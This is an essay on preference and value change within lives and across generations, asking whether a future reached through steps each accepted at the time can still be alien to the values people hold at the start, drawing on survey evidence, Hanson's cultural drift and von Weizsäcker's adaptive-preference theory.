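# Preference change over time, and whether a future reached by consent can still be alien to present values

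## What the question is, and what "alien" can mean

People's preferences and values change, both within a single life and from one generation to the next. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, mostly takes a person's values as given, but ethics has to account for these changes. They create a problem over long periods, because a society might reach a condition that its earlier members would have rejected, even though each step was accepted by its members at the time.

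Suppose a few thousand people settle a valley. They mourn their dead for a year and decide common business by arguing in an open assembly. In the first generation, a doctor offers a safe drug that eases grief, and some widows ask for it. Their children see how much easier those widows had it, and most of them take the drug when a parent dies. The year of mourning shrinks to a week because hardly anyone needs longer. In the third generation, people discover that a slightly stronger dose also makes quarrels less heated. They start to see argument as bad manners, attendance at the assembly dwindles, and a private ballot replaces it with no votes against. By the fifth generation, nobody mourns, and funerals have stopped for lack of interest. People are healthy, gentle with each other and fond of their lives. Any of them may stop taking the drug, but few can think of a reason to.

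The founders would be appalled. To them, a man whom nobody grieves for is a man whom nobody loved.

No one in this story forced or tricked anyone. It follows a consent-respecting path, meaning a series of changes in which, at each step, the people then alive who were directly changed accepted the change voluntarily. The path leads to an alien future, meaning one that the people at the start would reject. Can this happen in real life, and if so, does that give anyone a reason to prevent it?

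These questions are easy to confuse, and an ancestor's horror bears mainly on the first. Someone could believe that history works like this all the time and still see nothing to prevent, because the fifth generation's lives are theirs to run. It also matters who "anyone" is. The founders have a motive to prevent the change but will be dead, the people midway through have values that have already partly changed, and the people at the end see no problem.

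### Preferences, values and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent, who may be one person or a group, ranks X above Y. An agent holds a preference at a particular time, so someone can reverse her ranking ten years later without contradicting herself. Preferences also depend on purposes. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A new preference may therefore reflect only a change of plan.

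A value is a lasting standard by which a person forms preferences and judges lives and societies. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz uses the word in much the same way, and writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values apply across situations, unlike attitudes and norms. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) uses the same definition and gives honesty and obedience as examples, since either can matter at work, in sport or among friends.

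Schwartz also holds that each person's values are ranked by importance, and that people act on the trade-offs between them. The valley's founders liked peace and quiet too, but they ranked it below loyalty to the dead. A community can therefore come to live by priorities its founders would find monstrous without gaining or losing any values.

Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate on a similar point between the economist Robin Hanson and an opponent named Katja. Katja enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she does not want to stop valuing having food she likes. She distinguishes such momentary tastes from values about what the world should be like. When Hanson asks for a value change that worries her, she suggests AIs that just want to make profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit. That is true, but her worry seems to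 be mostly that the AIs would want nothing else.

Beliefs differ from both preferences and values in what philosophers call direction of fit. When a belief and the world disagree, the belief is at fault. When a desire and the world disagree, the person has a motive to change the world. (Schwartz himself classes values as beliefs charged with feeling, so the line is less clean in psychology than in philosophy.)

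### Correction, drift and manipulation

Some changes of preference correct a mistake. A person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities; if she stops believing it, she may well drop the preference. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of this in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Let u(w) be how good the person thinks each complete possible world w is. The utility of an option X is then the probability-weighted average of u over the worlds in which X is true:

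U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

When she accepts a proposition A, the new utility of X is the old utility of X and A together, U(A ∩ X). This changes her probabilities but not u.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder thinks the grief drug has a four-in-five chance of leaving people numb, which she rates at −10, and a one-in-five chance of leaving them merely steadier, which she rates at +5. The expected value of taking the drug is −7 and that of going without is 0, so she refuses it. A long trial then convinces her that the drug never causes numbness. Its expected value is now +5, and she takes it. Her preference has reversed, but she has done better by every standard she started with.

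Value drift is change in values that is not a response to new facts or better reasons. In the formula, u itself changes. In the encyclopedia's example, a man tires of mustard A and comes to prefer mustard C, having learned nothing new about either. If he used to rank a third brand, B, between the two, the reversal does not determine whether B now comes last or in the middle. More is at stake when a community starts to rank calm above loyalty, but that shift alone likewise does not determine how it now ranks candour or courage.

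The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. On that view, the valley's later generations want what the founders wanted but face different conditions. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that belief-based models can cover every case. That seems right for the valley, where the drug changes what people care about.

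Philosophers disagree more deeply about how far correction can reach. Followers of David Hume hold that nobody can be mistaken in an intrinsic preference, one that does not depend on other preferences. Critics can fault a preference only for resting on false beliefs or for being inconsistent with other preferences. If so, any change in the founders' deepest values that does more than correct false beliefs and inconsistencies counts as drift, including changes that most people now regard as moral progress. Some philosophers reply that certain preferences are a kind of belief, in which case a community could find out that it had been wrong to prize mourning. Since the dispute is open, "drift" is best read as a description of how a change came about, and a change that counts as drift can still be an improvement.

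Manipulation involves another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X but has failed to persuade her with reasons and does not want to use force. He can still make her feel guilty, nag her, stoke a fear or undermine her trust in her own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say that manipulators bypass the target's reasoning, others that they trick the target, and others that they apply a kind of pressure. One influential definition treats manipulation as hidden influence, which fits deception well but not nagging, because people usually notice when they are being nagged. There is wider agreement, at least among medical ethicists, that manipulation undermines consent.

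A manipulated change of values will usually be drift as well, since the people manipulated are not responding to good reasons. It needs its own name because the objection to it is different. Suppose that, to sell more of the drug, the valley's doctor had spread a rumour that people who mourned for a long time were mentally weak. The fifth generation might look the same, but the founders would have someone to blame, and the change would no longer have come about by consent.

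It would be a weak defence for the doctor to point out that neighbours and parents shape everyone's values anyway, mostly without argument. The same entry answers defences of this type with the example of a packed subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not permit a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

### Three senses of "alien"

A future can be alien in the weak sense of being unfamiliar. People there speak, eat, work and marry in ways that no one now would recognise. In *Transcript of EP 235*, from The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson remarks that old people find the world changed in ways that seemed reasonable to them, such as new houses, freeways and gadgets, and also in what look like its deepest values. Changes of the first kind only make the world unfamiliar. Unless someone values sameness for its own sake, she loses nothing in a merely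 unfamiliar future, and someone who values discovery may want one.

Or present people might reject a future at first sight, and would vote against it if they could. This is better evidence of a conflict of values, but still weak. The founder who walks into the fifth-generation valley may assume that somebody has drugged the inhabitants by force, or she may take the lack of funerals as a sign of contempt. She might keep her objection once she learns the history, but if she drops it, the valley never conflicted with her values.

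In the remaining sense, a future is alien if someone would reject it even after fully understanding it. Here the founder knows what happened, how the people live and how they would defend themselves, and after careful thought she still rejects their future. Her rejection doesn't rest on a mistake that could be corrected, so the future is a loss by her standards. This is the only sense in which present values clearly stand to lose something.

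A clear threat to her values does not by itself give anyone a reason to act, since her values might be poor ones or might have no claim on people born a century later. But any reason the founders could offer has to start from this sort of rejection, because without it they are defending their habits or first impressions.

A future can fail on reflection without shocking anyone, so these senses are not degrees of strangeness with the last at the far end. Imagine that the valley had kept the funerals, the black clothes and the speeches, but that the people attending felt nothing. A visiting founder would be moved. She would need weeks to find out what was missing, and might then be more upset than if the funerals had gone. Anyone who relies on shock to identify bad futures will miss some of them and wrongly flag many harmless ones.

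"Full understanding" has its own difficulty, because some ways of understanding a life change the person who is meant to judge it. If the founder takes the drug to learn what life in the valley is like from the inside, she will probably come to approve, but her approval will show little because the drug itself produces approval. If she refuses it, the inhabitants can say that she has missed the main thing. Partly to get around this problem, philosophers have tried to define idealised values, which are those a person would hold after learning more and reflecting well.

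### How past people would judge the present

One way to consider how people today would react to the distant future is to ask how people from the past would react to the present. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009), a writer on rationality and AI, imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin was intelligent and forward-looking enough that he would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A future that goes well should provoke the same reactions in people today, because the improvements themselves, rather than some dark secret behind them, would be hard to take without time to adapt.

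If Yudkowsky is right about Franklin, a person can reject a future at first sight without rejecting it after fully understanding it, and a proposal that shocks nobody may have been designed mainly to reassure. It does not follow that a shocking future is a good one. Yudkowsky calls that inference an annoying non sequitur and thinks that only a few discomforts come from things getting better.

Franklin is also a convenient choice. A devout farmer of the same decade might learn all about antibiotics and central heating, agree that both are splendid, and still think that a people who had largely stopped fearing God had made a terrible bargain. She would be rejecting our world with full understanding unless her faith is itself a factual mistake, and she would say that the mistake is ours. Both thought experiments are guesses, but the farmer example suggests that the answer varies a great deal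 with who is judging.

Yudkowsky also tried something closer to an experiment on himself. He set out to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, and he included every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. This world has no textbooks, and people don't discuss science in public for the same reason we don't give away the end of a film. He expected to be uncomfortable there, but he found it more and more appealing and began to think that abolishing textbooks might really be a good idea.

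His first reaction may have faded because he came to understand the world better. Or dwelling on an attractive picture may have shifted his values, and he was uneasy enough about its pull to hesitate over publishing the story. We can't tell from his report which explanation is right. He also included only ideas he could already see a case for, so the exercise provides little evidence about futures that nobody selected in this way.

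In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger Algon (2025) goes through the standard examples of people predicting ruin from new things and finds that much of what they predicted took place. Books weakened the habit of memorising long poems, machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses bred revolutionaries, and the divorce rate shot up after divorce became easier. People who warned that accepting homosexuality would lead to the acceptance of much else would, by their own standards, consider themselves vindicated. Algon is replying to the familiar argument that the latest warnings deserve little attention because people have always made such predictions and the world has thrived.

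Algon still thinks the changes were worth it on net, and stresses that this is a judgement "in my view". The ancients might think that people who rarely recite poetry or sing together, and who keep their children from roaming alone, live poor lives. So a forecaster can predict the outcome accurately and still disagree with the descendants about whether it is bad. The descendants may say "We tried it and we like it", as the fifth generation in the valley would, but their approval does not settle who is right. They would approve whether the change was an improvement or had merely shifted their values to match.

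The essay is weaker as history. Algon offers no data for the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and a rise in divorce after a change in the law may partly continue the trend that produced the law. The examples are also not a representative sample. Many warnings were wrong, such as the warning that Dungeons & Dragons would turn its players into Satanists, and Algon concedes that the feared dangers often did not arrive in full. The essay undermines the claim that doomsayers are always wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often they are right.

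Many such warnings also have a more ordinary explanation. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, trace the belief that the young are in decline back to at least the fifth century BCE. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Kids These Days*, Protzko regards this belief as a trick of memory. If older people make this complaint in every period, whatever the young are doing, the complaint alone is poor evidence that anything of value has been lost.

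The more interesting warnings were more specific. Protzko and Schooler quote Socrates, as Plato reports him, predicting that writing would make learners forgetful because they would stop using their memories. He was roughly right about the mechanism, and hardly anyone now complains about books. But we have only his view of writing from when it was still fairly new in Greek life. To call the present alien to him in the sense that counts, we would need to know whether he would still object after a year of using a good library.

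## How values change within lives and across generations

In the valley, hardly anyone changed their own values. A few widows took a drug, and their children grew up with different expectations of what a death would feel like. Values in real societies also change both when living people revise theirs and when new people with different values replace those who die. The difference matters for consent because we can ask someone whose values have changed whether she welcomes the change, but the dead have no say, and the young never held the earlier values and so can't compare them with their own.

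### How one person's values change

Learning something may change a person's values as well as her beliefs. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, give the example of a woman who doubts that mothers with jobs can be as close to their children as mothers who stay at home. They suggest that she might revise her view after getting to know some working mothers. That revision would only correct a belief, but she may also come to care less about whether mothers stay at home, and she probably couldn't say when one change turned into the other.

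Habit changes values more slowly. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends make it harder to stop. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in public behaviour, such as churchgoing or meeting friends in bars, lasted more often than changes in private opinion. Americans who switched party were also more likely to stick with the change than those who moved between "liberal" and "conservative".

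People also adjust to their circumstances, though surveys can overstate how much. Americans' confidence in the executive branch changed a great deal after 2008, but by then they were judging a different president. Other adjustments do change what people want, as when someone stops wanting what she can no longer have.

Other people also influence a person's views. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, cites studies in which voters changed their position on a policy after hearing from political leaders, and others in which people's views about social groups changed along with their friends and acquaintances.

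Major life events, such as a marriage, a migration or a degree, often combine all of these, but their average effects can be modest. One study that Edelmann and colleagues discuss compared people who had graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences with people who had no degree. Its largest estimated effect was that the degree raised moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with such a degree would be more relativist than a randomly chosen person without a degree about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A modest average can still include a few people who changed drastically.

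Finally, doctors can change what people want by acting on the brain. Drugs that mimic dopamine, a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, lead some patients to gamble compulsively, and the urge often fades when they stop taking the drug. These patients had learned nothing new about gambling. The valley's grief drug is an invented case of the same kind. We can learn little about such changes from population surveys because so few people have yet undergone them.

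### How much adults change

People who look back over ten years usually say they have changed a good deal, while people who look ahead ten years expect to change little. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported this gap in a series of studies of more than 19,000 people, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

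In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security. They then rated the same values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The psychologists compared the forecasts of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, so that both covered the same decade of life. The forecasters expected less change than the older people remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

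A smaller study measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see a performance now by the band they had loved ten years ago.

These comparisons rely on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two results was 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean no change. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggests that people remembered their past personalities about right but predicted too little change.

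Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objects that the American panel had used a different personality test, which makes the comparison indirect. He also objects that a person may expect to change without knowing in which direction, so her best single guess is that she will stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to meet this second objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. But they made neither the panel comparison nor this later check for values, so the finding about values, which matters most here, is the least secure.

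The better method is to interview the same people repeatedly, but people can give different answers to the same question for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, including drinking, child dependants, past violent crimes, years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add.

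Each session had 60 such choices, including six that were repeated in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, within about two weeks, departed from their usual answers to the repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of this variation may not have been random. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were working out what they cared about, or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

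Random errors in survey answers can look like changes in values. Suppose everyone has a fixed view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, independently in each interview. About 18% of people (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) would then answer differently in two interviews, even though nobody had changed their mind.

A third interview helps to separate lasting changes from slips in answering. If everyone who switched between the first and second interviews had simply slipped, about half would have slipped the first time and half the second. In the third interview, about half would then repeat their newer answer and half would go back to the older one. If clearly more than half stick with the newer answer, some of the changes have lasted.

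Kiley and Vaisey applied a test based on this logic to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. By chance alone, about 129 of them would have given the newer answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count about 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample.

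That count is probably too low. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had kept their newer answer by chance, the total would also be 147, and the share would be closer to 1.6%. Even so, about 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and it was rare on most of the rest.

The test also ignores any shift that moves everybody in the same direction, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. If all Americans had become slightly more tolerant together, the test would have missed it. Yet this is the kind of shift that could lead a society to values its earlier members would reject.

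Edelmann and colleagues allow for a shared trend as well as a separate one for each person. They analysed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and split the variation in answers into stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and fluctuation. Their measure is

ω = lasting change / (lasting change + stable differences)

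If stable differences made up 62% of the variation, lasting change 6% and fluctuation the remaining 32%, ω would be 6/68, or about 9%. That is close to the median of 9.4%, and ω didn't exceed 26% for any question. The stable differences include the effects of whatever people had gone through before the panel began, so a low ω doesn't mean everyone's values were fixed in childhood.

Longer panel studies show more change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch argues that people continue to change after their early years. Edelmann and colleagues count 297 of 428 questions on which he found steady change, averaging only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that rate for fifty years would shift by about a third of a standard deviation.

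This fits poorly with the end-of-history illusion. If adults' values really change so little, the people who expected to stay much the same may have been fairly accurate, and those who remembered great changes may have been flattering themselves. The studies used different questions, so this is only a suspicion, but it would be unwise to treat people's failure to foresee changes in their values as an established fact.

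### When nobody changes their mind

Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults seldom change their views permanently, how did support fall so far?

Much of the change in a society's values may come from new adults replacing those who die. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20% support some practice. Over the years, 400 people die, 80 of them supporters and 320 opponents. The 400 people who replace them grew up in different conditions, and 60% of them, or 240, support the practice. With the 120 surviving supporters, that makes 360, so support has risen from 20% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

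In general, if a share r of the population has been replaced, support is

S = (1 − r) × 20% + r × 60%

Support reaches half when r is 75%. Sociologists call this process cohort replacement, and it can change opinion only so fast. In a town of constant size where everyone lives to 80, about one person in 80 is replaced each year, so the rise to 36% takes 32 years and reaching half takes 60. When opinion changes much faster than that, living people must be changing their minds.

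The 400 who died never agreed to the shift, and most of them opposed the practice. The newcomers didn't agree to it either, since they never held the old view. No living adult's values changed, so the town has followed a consent-respecting path even though nobody consented to the shift. Upbringing arguably changes children directly, but small children can't meaningfully consent to any upbringing, whether it passes on the old values or new ones.

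The example assumes that people keep the values they grew up with. If instead support in every generation starts at 60% and falls to 20% with age, the young will always differ from the old and the town as a whole will never change. A survey taken at one date can't distinguish the two cases. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* raises this problem with most of the evidence on how adults' values develop, which comes from studies that compared people of different ages at a single time.

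Repeated interviews with the same people suggest that, on many subjects, a society's values change because new generations replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting individual change on more than half of the questions about gender, family, race and civil liberties. On a few questions, including whether people can be trusted, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Gay rights were an exception, as all six questions showed lasting change among people already in the survey, at a time when the issue was constantly in the news. So a society's values can also change through persuasion, and in that case there are at least people who can explain why they changed their minds.

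### Are countries moving in the same direction?

Over the past half-century, many countries have put more weight on independence and self-expression. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved that way between 1960 and 2011. *Cultural Foundations of the Second Demographic Transition* reconstructs the values of 1960 and 2010 and finds that support for equality between the sexes rose while trust in other people fell. Few readers would call both changes progress. The 1960 figures are estimates based on the values that later generations inherited, not answers people gave in 1960.

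Countries' values can move in a shared direction without becoming more alike. The World Values Survey has used many of the same questions around the world since 1981. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people naming obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Across 76 countries, average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The gap grew most over tolerance of things such as homosexuality and euthanasia, largely because attitudes shifted in rich Western countries but not in much of Africa and Asia. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, grew more alike, and most of the global widening took place before the 2010s.

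By contrast, *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2024) compared more than 450,000 people from 118 countries and territories and found that preferences differ less between countries among people born later. The study covered patience, willingness to take risks and attitudes such as trust, whereas the widest gaps in the World Values Survey concern what people think is morally acceptable. Young Australians and young Pakistanis could well have become more alike in how they save money and less alike in how they think children should behave.

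Education may be one force for convergence. According to LSE (2026), a study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries found that people with more education hold values closer to those of Western societies. This correlation may not be causal, since families who already lean that way may keep their children in school longer. King's College London's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026) announces funding for the British part of the next European Values Study, which will provide newer data and run in the same year as the World Values Survey in Britain.

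### Hanson's account of cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks the way values change has become more dangerous. He compares cultures to species. For most of history, people lived in many small cultures, each with its own norms about work, marriage and war. A culture that adopted a harmful norm grew poorer, shrank or lost its land, and its neighbours copied other cultures instead. Norms drifted, but selection kept removing the worst ones.

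Hanson argues that three things have since gone wrong. Trade, travel and media have merged the small cultures into a few very large ones, leaving less variety for selection to act on. Wealth and peace have weakened selection by allowing a culture with harmful norms to survive for a long time. Norms also change faster. He calls the result cultural drift, and his main example is the fall in birth rates.

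The mathematics of random walks helps explain the worry. If a norm moves one unit in a random direction each generation, its typical distance from the start after n generations is √n units, so 3 units after nine generations and 10 after a hundred. Doubling the size of the steps doubles the distance. Among a thousand cultures, some will stay near the start by luck and can take over from those that drift into trouble, but a single world culture has no others to take over from it.

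Hanson's drift differs from value drift in the earlier sense, which is change without new facts or better reasons. A norm that spread because people with rival norms starved didn't spread because of better reasons, so many traditional values are products of value drift in that earlier sense. Hanson regrets the loss of the selection that later filtered such values.

The evidence on variety is mixed. Convergence within regions fits his account, but the widening gap between the West and much of the world does not, unless the people who set the norms are converging while everyone else diverges. He also needs a comparison with the variety among medieval villages, which surveys that began in 1981 can't provide. As for speed, most adults' values change slowly, although each generation may now start further from its parents' values than earlier generations did.

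One can also doubt that selection was ever much of a guardian. It favoured whatever helped a culture to last, and slaveholding societies lasted for centuries. Hanson could reply that a culture that dies out preserves none of its values, good or bad. That is true, but people don't have to wait for their culture to die in order to notice a problem. They can see that schools are closing for lack of children and argue about what to do. The difficulty for this more hopeful view is that they will judge the problem by the values they have by then, and a generation that prefers small families may not see one. (Hanson's doubts about whether we should control our descendants at all are a separate matter.)

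### Does biology keep values within bounds?

Human nature may put some changes in values out of reach. People everywhere need food, sleep and company, and their infants are helpless for years. A society that taught its members to despise all three needs, or to ignore babies, would not last. Most people also find it hard to stop loving their children or fearing pain, whatever their culture teaches. If human nature always limits values in these ways, a distant future may look strange but ought to contain much that we would recognise.

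The bounds are harder to locate. Differences between men and women offer a partial test, because some researchers trace them to evolution and others to social conditions. Earlier studies had found larger differences in richer and more equal countries, and one possible reason is that people there were freer to follow inborn inclinations. *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2026) compared generations within countries, using surveys of 460,000 people. After correcting for age, it found smaller gaps in all these traits among people born later. The gaps shrank by about 22% on average between those born in the 1950s and those born in the 1980s.

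So social conditions account for at least part of the difference. The remaining 78% might be inborn, or it might be disappearing. Even if all of it disappeared, we would learn little about the traits that men and women share, and the argument from biology relies mostly on those.

Whatever limits biology sets on human values, they are wide. People with much the same biology as ours have practised human sacrifice and founded hospitals. The valley's founders would not have been comforted to know that their descendants still ate, slept and raised children. These limits hold only as long as people don't alter the biology behind them. The grief drug acts on one of the responses that might have kept the valley's values from changing, and a society that could alter such responses at will would need something other than biology to limit how far its values could change.

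The philosopher John Danaher has proposed "axiological futurism", the systematic study of the range of possible future values (axiology is the theory of value). In a 2021 article of that name, he argues that this work is needed alongside other research on the future, sets out methods for it, and sketches the values people might plausibly hold over the coming decades. He describes these as a space of possibilities, so the study doesn't depend on predicting which will come about.

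Such a map would have helped the valley's founders, who might have asked what else people would stop doing once grief was easy to avoid. But people can map only the values they can imagine. An American in 1972 could easily have included a future in which hardly anyone objected to interracial marriage, since more than half the country already didn't support a ban. A future in which two men could marry would have been harder to imagine.

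## How steps that each win approval can lead to an end the start rejects

The valley's founders would have refused the fifth generation's way of life if someone had offered it to them all at once. Instead, each generation considered a much smaller change, and only after getting used to the last one.

Imagine a line on which every point is a way of life, and the lives further along are calmer, with less grief and less argument. People would like a bit more calm but are wary of going far from what they know. They score a move of d units forward, from wherever they are now, at

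d − 0.1d²

With these invented numbers, a move of 5 scores 5 − 2.5 = +2.5. No other move scores higher, so people make it. Once they are used to the new point, they judge moves from there, and another move of 5 also scores +2.5. Ten such moves take them 50 units along the line. But at the starting point, they would have scored a single move of 50 at 50 − 250 = −200.

People at the end don't want to go back either. For a backward move, d is negative, so the return scores −50 − 250 = −300. People at each end reject the other end, although every move between them was the one people liked best at the time. Adding up the ten scores to get a gain of 25 would be meaningless, because they come from ten different sets of preferences.

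People go this far only because their preferences change along the way. If they kept judging by their starting preferences, they would stop after one move, because a second would lower their score from +2.5 back to 0.

### Improvement when the yardstick moves

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also changes those preferences, the standard depends on the thing being judged. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table, and tries to show that some measurement is still possible.

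He assumes that if a person's circumstances stay the same for long enough, her preferences settle into a form that depends on those circumstances. In his simplest model, they settle after one period, so she judges today's options by the preferences that yesterday's circumstances gave her. An improvement sequence is a series of moves, each of which she favors under the preferences she holds just before making it. The ten moves along the line form such a sequence.

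Von Weizsäcker then adds the condition that preferences are "adaptive", meaning that if people who are used to x prefer y to x, they still prefer y once they are used to it. Under this condition, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after she moves there. The condition also allows for a person who would want to stay in whichever city she was used to. Philosophers use "adaptive preference" to mean a preference shaped by limited options, so "status-quo-favouring" is a clearer name for von Weizsäcker's kind.

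His first theorem is that if preferences favour the status quo in this way, no improvement sequence ever returns to its starting point. The theorem also needs three technical assumptions:

- Continuity: a slight change in the options or in the person's tastes doesn't reverse a clear preference.
- Non-satiation: people always prefer more of the goods in question.
- Regularity: this restricts how the trade-offs that people accept under one set of preferences can overlap with those they accept under another.

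The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. He assumes that satisfaction can be measured in numbers and that people get the most out of any circumstances once they are used to them. Each move in an improvement sequence raises satisfaction, judged by the preferences people hold when they make it. Getting used to the new circumstances then raises satisfaction further or leaves it unchanged. So people settled at each stop are more satisfied than they were when settled at the one before. The sequence therefore can't return to its start, because the same circumstances would have to give people more satisfaction than they did at the beginning.

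Under some further conditions, a function V, which he calls a quasi-utility function, also orders all the possible states. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. Von Weizsäcker's earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), offers this ordering as the basis for a reasonable concept of progress.

### Reachable does not mean approved

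V measures which states people can reach from which others by steps they approve, not how good a state is. The line of calmer lives can't illustrate this difference within von Weizsäcker's theory, because people on it don't always want more, which breaks his non-satiation assumption. A slightly more complex invented example meets his conditions.

Suppose people want company and comfort, and care more about whichever they are used to having more of. Someone used to x₁ units of company and x₂ units of comfort scores any other combination, y₁ and y₂, at

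x₁ ln y₁ + x₂ ln y₂

The formula implies that, for very small changes, she will swap company for comfort one for one, whatever mix she is used to. So she accepts any small enough swap that increases her total, and V can be that total, x₁ + x₂.

Suppose the founders have 9 units of company and 1 of comfort, a total of 10. Their descendants make a hundred swaps, each giving up 0.08 units of company for 0.09 of comfort. Every swap is an improvement by the preferences they hold at the time. They end up with 1 unit of company and 10 of comfort, a total of 11, so V has risen. Yet the whole change scores about −17.5 by the founders' preferences, and a return would score about −20.8 by the descendants' preferences.

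Von Weizsäcker recognizes that small steps may lead people to a place they would refuse to jump to. He finds this promising because, if people can get from A to B by improvements but not back, B may in some sense be better. The founders could see the same theorem as bad news, since it means their descendants will never return to the starting point by steps they approve of.

Von Weizsäcker connects V to people's welfare through an assumption he calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way, provided they expect that such sequences never lead back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption and appeals to everyday life. He is probably right about rising incomes, his main concern, since few people turn down a pay rise for fear that it will change their tastes.

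The axiom is much less plausible for the valley, because it protects people only from returning to where they began, and the founders were afraid of ending up somewhere else. A founder who could see all ten moves along the line would compare staying put, at 0, with an end she scores at −200, and might well refuse the first move even though she likes it. Von Weizsäcker compares each moment only with the recent past, partly because the past is settled while the future is uncertain. Most people decide in much this way, but founders who do so have no assurance about where the steps lead.

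Extending the 2013 theorems from consumers to generations is also an analogy. The theorems concern one person whose tastes depend on what she has consumed. They carry over to a society best if children's values come from the world they grow up in, since children have no old habits to unlearn. But children also react against their parents' world, and the theorems may not apply when they do.

### Going round in circles

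Von Weizsäcker calls people's preferences "anti-adaptive" when having something makes them value it less. If everyone raised in a strict home wants a relaxed one for their own children, and everyone raised in a relaxed home wants a strict one, then each generation sees its change as an improvement, but every second change restores the original kind of home.

Preferences that favour the status quo can also cycle if there are only a few separate options. Von Weizsäcker gives an abstract example with three states. Suppose a town can run its affairs through an open assembly (A), a private ballot (B) or a hired manager (C), and that how its people rank these depends on which one they are used to.

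| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, assembly | B | A | C |
| B, ballot | C | B | A |
| C, manager | A | C | B |

Suppose a town that is used to governing by assembly votes unanimously to switch to the ballot. Once people are used to the ballot, they vote unanimously for a manager, and later they vote to bring back the assembly. After each change they still prefer what they have to what they just gave up, so the condition about Berlin and Paris holds throughout. Yet the town is back where it started, has paid for three reorganisations, and is about to ask for the ballot again. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes goods that people can trade in small amounts, and forms of government can't be divided that way.

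People might welcome every change in a long series and still gain nothing, so their approval of each one doesn't by itself justify the series. Someone who had lived through all three systems might spot the problem, but if each lasts for a couple of generations, nobody will live long enough to see all three.

### Many small random changes

In the examples so far, people's values move in a definite direction or around a loop. Values could also end up far from where they began through changes that follow no overall direction.

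Suppose each generation answered a very long list of questions about values, and the average answers of neighbouring generations had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Parents and children would hardly notice the difference. If each generation's departures from its parents are independent of everything that came before, the correlation between the first generation and the one n generations later is 0.98ⁿ. At 25 years to a generation, that is about 0.55 after 750 years (30 generations) and 0.13 after 2,500 years (100 generations). By then, the first generation's answers would account for less than 2% of the variation in their descendants' answers.

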